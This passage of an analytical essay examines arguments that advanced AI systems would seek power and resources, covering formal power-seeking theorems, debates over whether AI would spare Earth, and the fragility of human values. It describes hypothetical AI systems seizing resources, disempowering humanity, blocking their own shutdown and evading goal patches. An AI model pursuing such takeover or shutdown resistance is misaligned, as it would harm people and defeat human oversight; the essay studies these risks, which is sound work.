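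The agent is also an unbounded optimiser, meaning it finds the best strategy however hard the search, which no real system can do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the model may reveal little about which strategies a limited algorithm will find. They claim only that a powerful system that roughly maximises utility would probably strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. The model therefore doesn't show how capable a system must be before it would do this.

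Finally, the model places the agent outside its environment. The agent isn't made of matter in any region, and nothing in a region can break it unless the modeller adds a special rule, which makes self-preservation awkward to study. The model also lacks a proper treatment of rivals, since it can include other agents only as part of a region's behaviour and assumes that the agent can predict what they will do.

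### Resources elsewhere

The theorems apply to Earth only if an AI system would get more out of the planet than it put in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite estimates by Freitas that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. They add that people have easily gained a surplus from Earth's resources, so a more capable system should be able to do the same.

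On these figures, burning everything alive on a square metre yields as much energy as ten days of sunlight. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives the same ratio from memory and argues that the extra energy would let an AI system carry out its plans faster. But the system could burn the biomass only once, and a year of sunlight on that square metre provides more than 35 times as much energy. For a system that plans years ahead, the land and the light are worth much more than the organisms. This doesn't help people much, because they need the same land and light.

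In *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler argues that there will be no conflict because resources are so abundant. He points out that humans are adapted to a thin layer of oxygen around one small planet, while AI systems could live anywhere in the universe. He predicts that they will leave Earth for good, much as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley, where our species began.

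But better resources elsewhere are not enough to protect Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares grant that it may be easier to cool computers in space or to harvest sunlight in the asteroid belt. An agent that does those things can also take Earth's resources, and it has reason to leave them alone only if taking them would use up more resources than it would gain. Tipler says that AI systems may take Mars or the Moon apart, so he needs some reason for them to spare Earth. His comparison with the Rift Valley doesn't provide one, since people still live there and use the land. He also expects AI systems to have a non-violent scientific attitude, but that is a claim about their values rather than about how much room they have.

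An AI system could also destroy life on Earth from a distance. Soares imagines one that freezes Earth by enclosing the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's whole output. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that leaving a gap for Earth would use about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, which Arnault could easily afford but won't hand over unless he wants to.

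Whether abundance reduces the incentive depends on the goal. Suppose region a of the Bit Universe started with four billion 0s and region h still had four 1s. The agent could end with two billion 1s in region a if it left h alone, and two more if it burned h. That is the same gain as in the small example, and because the agent values each additional 1 as much as the last, its reason to burn h is just as strong.

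If the agent's utility for region a were the square root of the number of 1s there, burning h would add about 0.59 in the small universe and only about 0.00002 in the large one, so abundance would make h much less attractive. But an agent indifferent to h would still burn it, because any gain, however small, is enough for Theorem 2.

Theorem 2 doesn't apply if the agent can satisfy its goal completely without Earth. An AI system might, for example, need only a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky's MIRI essay gives two reasons not to rely on this. He argues that companies would regard a system that did very little as a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also expects training to produce goals with many parts, at least one of which the system could always advance a little further by using more energy. The first argument is more convincing, but it shows only that someone will probably try to build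 a more ambitious system. The second is a conjecture about training, and researchers who work on limited optimisation hope to build systems for which it is false.

### Trade and dependence

Other critics think AI systems would have better ways than force to get resources from people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Mark Waser, who argued in 2008 that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. They also cite J. Storrs Hall, who suggested in 2007 that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to benefit from trade.

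The economic case relies on David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the law with two invented countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
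| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia saves an hour and Sylvania saves five, even though Freedonia makes both products faster.

The example compares trading with being left alone and leaves out conquest. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* imagines an evil version of Ricardo whose England conquers Portugal. The dictator would still divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what he wanted. They would die if they refused to take part, whereas a country that refuses to trade in Ricardo's own model still provides for itself.

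An indifferent agent will therefore trade with people when it gets more by trading than by taking what they have. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think Waser is right as long as the machine isn't much more powerful than all of humanity. A system that no one could stop from rearranging the planet would compare what people could sell it with what it could make from their land, energy and matter. Soares makes a similar point about farm animals. People keep cows partly because they can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and many of those that remain are kept because people like them.

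Resistance can make trade the better option for the agent. Suppose the inhabitants of region h fought back, so that burning a bit there took two units of energy and yielded only one. Burning h would then lose energy, so the agent would leave it alone despite being indifferent to it. The region would be protected only until the agent found a way to overcome the resistance with less energy.

Writers who are more hopeful about trade usually have a different situation in mind. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that humans are not perfect substitutes for AI systems, so they can specialise and become more productive as AI labour multiplies. It also assumes that people control the wealth that automation creates. Under those conditions nobody can seize people's resources, and the remaining question is what their work will earn. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the law of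 comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but doesn't ensure that anyone's pay will be enough to live on.

Neyer (2022) raises a stronger objection in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*. He argues that the regional model leaves out the risk that the agent will break down. A real system needs electricity, replacement chips and people to repair its hardware. If its picture of the world is wrong, it might destroy something it depends on, mistaking it for a spare resource. Neyer, who worked on data centre reliability at Google, says that even getting a robot to reseat an optical cable reliably is very hard. He concludes that an AI system might look after the people around it because that would be the least risky way to survive.

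The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Neyer that this is a good argument against suddenly killing everyone, but not against gradually replacing people with machines. He added that rulers who needed cheap labour have often enslaved people. Neyer accepted the point about gradual replacement and suggested that a fully automated data centre that could repair itself would be an important warning sign. Their exchange suggests that dependence on human labour only delays the conflict. As with the farmers who feed the cancer laboratory's staff, the protection lasts until the system has another source of what it needs. How long that would take depends on robotics and supply chains, which the regional model does not cover.

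### Slight concern for people

All these arguments assume that the AI system is completely indifferent to people, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks their conclusions depend mostly on this assumption. In a comment on Soares's essay, he guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI system's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping Earth habitable might delay the system's expansion by about a month, which he considers negligible, and the energy in the biosphere matters even less. If the gain is that small, even a very weak preference about people, for or against them, would outweigh it.

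A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano says human societies would willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He argues that an AI system might have a similar slight concern for the civilisation that created it.

This is compatible with Theorem 3, which compares Δ with what the agent gains by taking the region's resources. In the Bit Universe with four billion 0s, burning h adds 2 to the agent's utility of two billion. The agent would spare the region if its goal included a separate term worth 3, just over a billionth of its total utility, for keeping h exactly as it is. But if it valued each 1 in region h at a hundredth of a 1 elsewhere, it would burn the region however large the universe was. Slight concern for people therefore protects them if it places a small fixed value on their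 survival, but not if it only places a small value on each atom they are made of.

Soares answers that making an AI system care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He considers it moderately likely that a system would care a little about something resembling humans. But he expects such a system to create an optimised facsimile of humanity, which he does not count as survival. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and then redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. Similarly, an agent in the Bit Universe that places a high weight on region h changes it from 1010 to 1111.

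Yudkowsky argues that a slight preference is unlikely to favour people in particular. Even if Arnault gave $77 each to random causes until his money ran out, he would reach fewer than three billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that. This argument is convincing only if AI preferences are something like a random draw. Christiano suggests they are not, because people built these systems, interact with them and would at first seem to be important actors in their world. He also expects AI preferences to be messy, like human ones, and so more likely to include some small concern for people. Neither side can derive what preferences a highly capable system would have, so their disagreement rests on different expectations about training.

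Yudkowsky and Soares restated their position in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement *Resources for Chapter 5* rejects hopeful scenarios mainly because humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and an AI system is unlikely to care about us even a little. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also in the supplement, they say that scenarios in which people survive are niche and that a smarter-than-human AI system would most likely consume the Earth for resources. They say the book's title isn't meant to express complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

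*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers it likely that humanity will survive but permanently lose power to AI systems, and suggests that this might happen if those systems gave human welfare at least slight weight. People might then live well on a tiny share of the available resources while AI systems kept the rest. Christiano likewise cares about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation, not only whether people survive.

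Soares argues that an indifferent system would also have a reason to kill people because they might build a second superintelligence to compete with it. He thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them forever. Christiano replies that a very powerful system could make itself safe from humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He agrees that killing people might be the easiest way for a weaker system to win a conflict.

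Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50 percent, and he considered conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely cause. His estimate of how little an AI system would gain from Earth depends on the system being able to wait. If several systems are competing, one that expands a few days sooner might end up with a much larger share of everything, so delaying a month to keep Earth habitable could make a system lose.

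## How many goals and agents the incentive covers

In the regional model, whether an agent strips a region depends on what the agent wants, but Omohundro and Bostrom made a wider claim, that survival and resources help with almost any goal. Testing that claim requires a way to count goals, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proposed one.

### Counting reward functions

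The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards. An agent moves among a finite number of states, and its current state and action determine how likely each next state is. A reward function assigns each state a number and serves as the agent's goal. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy yields the highest possible total reward. A reward t steps away counts for only γᵗ of its full value, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1.

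Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and the average runs over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

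Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with two doors. The left door leads to a room whose only exit leads to A, a final state that the agent can never leave. The right door leads to a room with three exits, which lead to final states B, C and D. Each final state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The left room then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, and the right room has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

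If the agent is so patient that only the final state matters, it goes left only when A has the highest reward of the four. Each final state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal for three quarters of reward functions. The fraction is the same for any continuous distribution, whatever its range, if the four rewards are drawn independently from it.

The proof by Turner and colleagues doesn't require the rewards to be independent. If a reward function makes the left door best, swapping the rewards of A and B and those of the two rooms makes the right door best. This pairs each reward function that favours left with a different one that favours right, so left can't be best in more than half of the ways to assign a given set of rewards to the states. With four different rewards for the final states, there are 24 assignments, and 18 of them favour the right door.

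Such models often represent shutdown as a single final state, like A. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck at "game over", while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to Pac-Man's usual score.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

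The result depends on how patient the agent is. If γ is 0, the agent in the hallway compares only the rewards of the two rooms, and each door is the better choice half the time. Turner and colleagues prove that the side with more options is the better choice at least as often as the other at every value of γ, but only if its options include an exact copy of the other side's, down to how long each state takes to reach. They concede that few environments are so symmetrical. Their more widely applicable theorem covers agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1.

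The theorems also concern options, not resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they write that they don't yet understand when seeking power takes power away from other agents. Keeping options open can also protect things. By their account, a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options. This protects the vase only until the robot has a use for the pieces, but it is still a reason to leave things intact, and it is missing from the argument from omission.

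Finally, the theorems describe optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. No trained system is optimal at anything as complicated as running a business, and a system trained on a reward need not adopt that reward as its goal. A later version of the paper, excerpted in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, states in a footnote that it assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. The footnote acknowledges that this is roughly true of a chess program rewarded for winning but false of some other systems.

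Alex Turner, the lead author, has become more doubtful about the approach. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural way to think about the properties people want from a very powerful AI system. On his website, TurnTrout, he calls the focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He prefers a later paper he wrote with Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which covers decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, including some that learn from experience. Its main idea is retargetability, meaning that changing the settings of a decision-making process can redirect it towards different outcomes. If most outcomes require staying active, most settings will produce an agent that stays active.

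Turner says this paper "has a shot of being applicable to realistic agents". Applying it requires assuming that changing the reward during training changes the goals a system ends up with in roughly the way the model describes, which Turner and Tadepalli present as speculation. Together, the two papers give a reason to expect a system to seek power when nothing is known about its goals. But developers usually know something about those goals, and they choose rewards to get particular behaviour.

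### Randomly chosen desires

Counting goals differently makes the tendency look weaker. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. The draw is unbiased towards any outcome and symmetric around an average, and how much Sia wants one outcome is independent of how much she wants another. For any two acts in a single decision, she is then equally likely to prefer either one.

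This is compatible with the three-quarters result. In the hallway, Sia has four complete plans, one for each final state, and each is equally likely to be her favourite. Three of them begin at the right-hand door. Gallow does find a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, and another towards keeping one's present desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the second bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

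The remaining bias Gallow identifies is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia has three acts to choose from. Two each guarantee a single outcome, and the third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. If her desires follow a normal distribution, she chooses the coin toss about 30 percent of the time and each of the others about 35 percent. She favors the coin toss less because averaging the values of two outcomes makes an extremely high value less likely. Gallow proves that with three acts, Sia chooses each at least a quarter of the time, however uncertain its results.

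These are tendencies, not guarantees, and Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better technology or resource acquisition. If Sia, his hypothetical agent, improved her own mind, she might leave more to chance, because she can't know what she would choose afterwards. Some ways of gaining power give an agent more choices but also make the future less predictable, so the bias towards having more choices conflicts with the bias towards leaving less to chance. When asked about such a case online, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

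The best reply is that Gallow's random desires have too little structure. An agent that wants paperclips values a world with a million and one of them about as much as a world with a million, but Sia, whose desires are random, might love the first world and hate the second. The argument about resources concerns goals that an agent can achieve more fully with more matter or energy, and almost none of Gallow's random desires are like that.

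But this reply also weakens the argument from counting. If the agent in the hallway regards B, C and D as nearly the same, the right door in effect offers one alternative instead of three, and the agent chooses it only about half the time. We can therefore infer little about an agent's incentives from the number of options unless the options differ in ways the agent cares about.

### Power that helps whatever the goal

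Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a stronger argument for seeking resources, one that doesn't require counting goals. He compares positions by the sets of lotteries they make available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In a weak position, an agent can give any one of them a probability of 50 percent, leaving 25 percent for each of the others. In a strong position, it can give any one of them 90 percent, leaving 5 percent for each of the others. Whichever outcome the agent likes best, it does better from the strong position.

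Tarsney proves that an agent maximising expected utility will choose the stronger position with probability 1 whenever that position expands what the agent can do in every direction, as it does here. The agent only needs to care which outcome occurs. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach that position. Money, energy and computing power may expand what an agent can do in this way, because they improve its chances at many different things. If the stronger position expands only some of the agent's abilities but removes none, a randomly generated agent is still more likely than not to choose it.

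Few real choices are so clear, since gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. For example, with three possible outcomes, position X lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. Position Y lets it give one outcome a 60 percent probability and leaves the others at 20 percent each.

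| Agent's goal | Expected utility in X | Expected utility in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome (utility 0, the others 1) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Reach one good outcome (utility 1, the others 0) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent chooses X if it is easy to please and Y if it is hard to please, so predicting its choice requires knowing something about its goals.

The prediction becomes more reliable as the available power approaches the ability to bring about any outcome at will. Almost every agent in the model would want such power, unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would require giving up too much. How much the theory predicts therefore depends on the state of the world when such systems exist. Tarsney thinks that a system with a good chance of near-absolute power would be strongly tempted to seek it. In a world of many competing powers like today's, the theory might predict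 very little about any one system's behavior.

### Thorstad's five challenges

An agent may find something useful and still not seek it. Thorstad (2024) writes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Gallow similarly says that being a billionaire would help him, but he won't try to become one because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure.

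Thorstad argues that predictions of catastrophe need more than a tendency to seek power. Agents would have to seek so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity. He raises five challenges to theorems that people cite as support for the claim that agents would seek this much, and directs them at both Turner's model and the regional model.

Thorstad calls the first challenge premise shifting, because the theorems prove something other than what the argument requires. Turner's theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and a system that resists shutdown threatens humanity only if it is also doing something dangerous. The regional model is about trade-offs between one place and another, which moral philosophers have long discussed. Thorstad is right that neither model proves that a catastrophe is likely. But the argument from misspecification has a weaker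 conclusion, that an agent has a reason to disrupt what its goal omits, and the regional theorems support this conclusion for agents indifferent to a region.

The "wise fool" problem is that the models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but with preferences as crude as a count of 1s. Thorstad thinks that reinforcement learning captures only a small part of human thought and may capture as little of an advanced AI system's. One reply is that the theorems concern which strategies rank highest, however an agent finds them. If taking a region's resources is the best strategy for some goal, a more sophisticated thinker with that goal is more likely to notice this. Like Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, this reply defends only the possibility of a wise agent with a crude goal.

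Thorstad also objects that the models describe what most reward functions would favour, whereas people choose reward functions deliberately. He suggests that designers in the regional model could simply give the human region a high weight, and the agent would then bring resources in instead of taking them out. But in the Bit Universe, a high weight made the agent overwrite the pattern the inhabitants liked, so designers have to specify what people value in a region as well as how much the region counts. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good rewards, but answer that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to specify.

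The most damaging challenge to Turner's theorems is about what Thorstad calls threat durability, meaning whether a danger would survive an easy fix. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. Suppose state A in the hallway becomes 97 such states, and the agent can stay in any of them. By the earlier method of counting, 97 percent of reward functions now favour going left, and the agent effectively switches itself off. Either this trick would work and the danger is easy to remove, or a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, which would mean that counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

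The second possibility is more plausible, and it makes Turner's counting argument weak for real systems. It does not affect Omohundro's original reason for expecting resistance to shutdown. His chess robot can't win games while it counts sheep, so it has a reason to stay out of Dreamland however many states Dreamland contains. That reason depends on the robot's goal, and would not apply to an agent that wanted only to count.

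Thorstad suggests easy fixes for the regional model too. Designers could limit how much utility an agent can gain, make it averse to risk, or have it estimate the probability that people would judge an action non-catastrophic and reduce the action's utility accordingly. The last fix depends on the estimate staying accurate while a capable system searches for high-scoring actions. Thorstad accepts that there may be good replies to these proposals but points out that the theorems don't provide them.

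The last of the five challenges is that the modelled agents are amoral. Thorstad describes someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these acts would favour something other than helping, but this gives no reason to expect a moderately decent person to hurt her. The answer is that moral understanding does not guarantee moral motivation. Thorstad recognises this distinction but says that a separate argument is needed to show that the agents would lack moral motivation. Neither model contains such an argument, so defenders have to rely on evidence about what training produces.

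Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that shuffled rewards are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has, not the values it might have had. An outsider who doesn't know an agent's values can still use Turner's theorems, but only if all the shuffled versions are about equally likely. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A chat reply like this is good evidence that a model can recognise a bad plan, but weaker evidence about what a system would do while pursuing a goal over many steps.

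### From useful to harmful

Three claims are easy to confuse: resources are useful for most goals, an agent will on balance seek them, and its seeking them will harm people. The first has the most support. Tarsney's results make it close to certain for resources that improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, whatever that goal is, although Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's also need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

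Whether an agent will seek resources depends on how much it stands to gain. Suppose a hypothetical robot has to fetch one coffee, and its goal scores 1 if the cup reaches the desk and 0 if it doesn't. Walking to the café and paying works 99 percent of the time, so no other plan can add more than 0.01 to the robot's expected score. Seizing the city's coffee supply might raise its chances to 99.9 percent if nobody interfered. But if the probability that someone stops the robot is above about 0.9 percent, paying is the better plan.

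The second robot has to obtain as many cups as possible. Honest trade would bring it a million, and a successful takeover of the world's farmland would bring a trillion. Even if failure would leave it with nothing, it prefers the takeover whenever the chance of success is better than one in a million. Because its goal has no upper limit, it has reason to take enormous risks that a robot fetching one coffee would hardly ever have reason to take.

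How long the takeover takes also matters. If it would take 20 years, and the second robot values a cup half as much for each year of waiting, the trillion cups are worth slightly less to it than a million today. It would then keep trading honestly even if the takeover were certain to succeed. In a related example from Gallow, a system has to bring a quart of milk as soon as possible, and developing advanced technology or hoarding resources would only delay the milk.

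However, a limited goal is not enough to make an agent safe. If seizing the supply had no risks or other drawbacks, the first robot would do it for the extra 0.9 percentage points, just as the enchanted broom keeps adding water.

A limited goal also does little to remove the reason to resist shutdown. If someone reaches for the first robot's off switch on the way to the café, the robot's chance of success will fall from 99 percent to zero unless it intervenes. Blocking the switch would be worth trying even if it worked only half the time. This incentive lasts until the coffee arrives, while a robot with an open-ended goal would have it indefinitely.

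Both calculations assume that the robots judge actions only by their consequences. A robot that always pays for what it takes would not steal the farmland, whatever the odds and whatever theft would achieve. Tarsney argues that an agent with completely unknown values is no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it, so the general tendency might still hold. But designers can try to build in the aversion, and we can't infer from the general tendency whether they will succeed.

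Seeking resources harms people only if one party's gain is another's loss. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza, all so accommodating that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. One agent's gain in power becomes another's loss when they want different things and won't give way. A robot that bought spare farmland from willing sellers would acquire resources without hurting the sellers, though it might still raise the price of food for everyone else.

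### Hard tasks and ambitious goals

If developers built only coffee-fetching robots, the robots would have a weak incentive to gather resources. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) agree that AI systems can be useful and safe at simple tasks, such as writing relatively simple code. They worry about systems that could carry out research on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer.

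Barnett and Gillen call a task hard if very few of the possible sequences of actions succeed and the system has to overcome new and varied obstacles. People must also define such a task by its outcome, because they don't know which steps will work. Nobody can write exact instructions for curing cancer, for example, as they can for baking a cake. Barnett and Gillen conclude that a system capable of this work would approximately choose its actions by their consequences. They don't claim that it would have to be superintelligent or perfectly consistent. They also say that training based on a system's behaviour specifies its goals very imprecisely, since many different goals fit the same behaviour.

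Their argument is persuasive about choosing by consequences but less so about open-ended goals. A cure for cancer is an outcome, but a system could achieve it and stop. Even with a definite end, a hard task can create strong incentives to acquire extra resources. The coffee robot had almost nothing to gain from them because its ordinary plan worked 99 percent of the time. The cancer system's laboratory plan had only a 60 percent chance of success, and taking over farmland and power stations could raise that to 90 percent.

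The size of this incentive therefore depends on how far a system's ordinary means fall short of its goal and on whether that goal has a limit. People most want powerful AI systems for tasks that existing means cannot accomplish. A research system could still work through permitted channels, such as by asking its operators for a second laboratory, and it would have good reason to do so if taking one without permission were likely to get it shut down.

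## How much of human value would have to be written down

One remedy for an incomplete goal is to add whatever it left out. On the recommendation platform, adding diversity to the goal raised true utility at the optimum from 14.1 to 17.3, and also adding well-being would have raised it to 20. But the people in that example valued only four things, each represented by a single number. Whether the remedy works for a powerful system in the real world depends on how long the full list is and how much harm it does to miss an item.

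### Complex and fragile values

Yudkowsky has long argued that human value is complex, in that no short rule generates everything people care about. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a page from a wiki where he and others described alignment problems, illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that are good in themselves. According to the page, nobody could encode the list in one page of Python, because it has many items and most would need a definition that separates their valuable forms from worthless ones. The page includes the caveat that nobody can conclusively establish that value is complex without first settling what makes something valuable.

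Attempts to reduce human values to a short rule tend to show how difficult that is. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that creativity and curiosity could come from the single goal of seeking observations that are unpredictable at first but turn out to follow a pattern. Soares points out that a machine could score well more easily by encrypting a long stream of highly regular data, watching it go by as apparent noise, and then revealing the key to itself. The noise would suddenly become predictable, but the machine would have discovered nothing.

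In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky also argues that losing just one dimension of value could leave the future almost worthless, even if every other dimension survived. He imagines a mind that has all human values except the dislike of repetition, so it replays one excellent experience until the end of time. Another values the feelings of discovery and love but not actual discoveries or partners, so it produces only the feelings. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He claims that more than one dimension of value is this important, but doesn't claim that all of them are.

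The claim that value is fragile is therefore a claim about how goods combine. On the platform, true utility was the sum of four attributes, so a goal that omitted well-being lost 13 percent of the best possible total. If true utility were the product of the four, the best state would score 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625, and the same omission would reduce the score to zero. Giving an attribute the wrong weight does much less damage than omitting it. A goal that gives well-being half its proper weight loses about 3 percent if the attributes are added and 24 percent if they are multiplied.

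Some of Yudkowsky's examples fit multiplication better than others. It is hard to see what would be good about love or discovery in a universe without anyone to experience them, though he isn't sure that a mind without consciousness is possible. The endless repetition of one superb experience is a less clear case, because someone who values pleasure for its own sake might consider it very good despite its lack of variety.

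Readers also questioned whether human values are as complex as they look. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of the essay, one commenter noted that the chess computer Deep Blue evaluated positions with a function of about 8,000 parts. Someone who lost the function but knew the aim was to win at chess could build another that worked just as well. On this view, human values are likewise just one way of implementing some simpler aim. Another commenter replied that if Deep Blue cared about the 8,000 parts for their own sake, replacing them would destroy everything it valued. This seems right about people, who don't value friendship only as a means to whatever purpose it served in evolution.

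Another objection is that capable agents would have boredom anyway because it is useful, since an agent that keeps doing the same thing has probably missed something better. Yudkowsky answers that most maximisers would explore only for as long as it helped them and then repeat the best option they had found, whereas people want novelty for its own sake. One commenter accepted this for a single dominant agent but expected competition among many agents to preserve variety.

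### Odd extremes of a definition

Even if designers listed everything people value, they would still have to define each item. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and then building a more intelligent system to maximise the happiness the first one recognised. Soares predicts that the second system would mass-produce cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser. In Yudkowsky's version, it would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard later acknowledged this flaw in his proposal.

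Arbital's *Edge instantiation* argues that this result depends on maximisation as well as ambiguity. A system that chose at random among all the things that count as smiles might choose something strange or something ordinary, but a maximiser reliably chooses the strange option because it can make more smiles if each one is smaller. For illustration, suppose a smiling doll could weigh one gram. Seventy kilograms of matter could then make either one smiling adult or 70,000 smiling dolls. If the recogniser accepts both, the dolls score 70,000 times as much.

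Russell's point about unconstrained variables also applies within a definition. The people who wrote the definition had only seen smiles on human-sized faces, so they had no reason to specify a smile's size or whether it belonged to someone.

A designer can forbid an extreme outcome they foresee, but the system may still cause it without breaking the rule. Suppose the owner of the enchanted broom tries to prevent a flood by ordering it not to move more than 50 kilograms of material. In a similar case on the Arbital page, the machine moves less than 50 kilograms to build helpers, which then build more helpers and flood the room.

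### A chain of patches

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a series of such repairs for a hypothetical AI system whose goal is to make people happy. At first the system tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it finds stronger methods, and its programmers block each one before the system can use it.

| What the system plans | What the programmers add to the goal |
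|---|---|
| Give people heroin | A penalty of 100 points for giving people heroin |
| Give people cocaine | Penalties for the other prohibited drugs |
| Invent a drug that isn't on the list | A penalty for forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate machine to give people heroin | The same penalty for all machines |
| Pay people to give others heroin | A penalty for anyone giving such drugs without consent, with exceptions for psychiatric care |
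| Advertise heroin so that people choose to take it | A penalty for AI systems that persuade people to use drugs |
| Alter people's brains to produce their own opiates | Nothing, because the programmers can no longer edit the goal |

After the sixth patch, the system goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the programmers have good reason to think they have succeeded. Their goal works for the plans the system can come up with at that stage, but it fails when the system becomes capable enough to find a plan that nobody had considered.

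A penalty blocks one plan without changing what made it score well. Heroin scored well because it produces intense pleasure with few resources, and cocaine scores well for the same reason. The best remaining plan is therefore likely to resemble the one the programmers just blocked. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that it may be just as dangerous.

Patching works in small worlds. If a noughts-and-crosses program has to avoid the centre square, its designers can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is equivalent to the centre. Chess has too many possibilities to check, but a chess program's designers can define checkmate exactly, so they don't need to keep patching the definition of a win. Designers can't check every way of making people happy or define happiness exactly, so a patch can leave a similar option open. Arbital compares this to how some businesses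 respond when a law bans a profitable practice, by adopting the closest practice that is still legal.

In a comment on the page, Christiano agreed that this kind of patching was hopeless, but he doubted that sensible developers would rely on it. He took the problem as a reason not to build systems that maximise an explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky replied that the two of them might really disagree about whether advanced systems would maximise anything over a wide range of options, which he expected such systems to do. The chain applies to systems that meet premise 2, but it doesn't show that all systems will meet it.

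### How much information a safe goal needs

The chain of patches doesn't show how many patches would be enough. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much information about people's values a goal must contain before a highly capable agent can maximise it safely.

In the model, an agent chooses a policy, which leads to an outcome, the entire history of what the agent will observe. True utility, or true reward, gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The agent knows how likely each policy is to produce each outcome, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected score on a proxy goal, or proxy reward.

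The model covers only goals that score outcomes. A goal can instead score actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate human engineers. Hard tasks such as curing cancer call for goals that score outcomes, but these are riskier because they let the agent use methods that no person would have tried.

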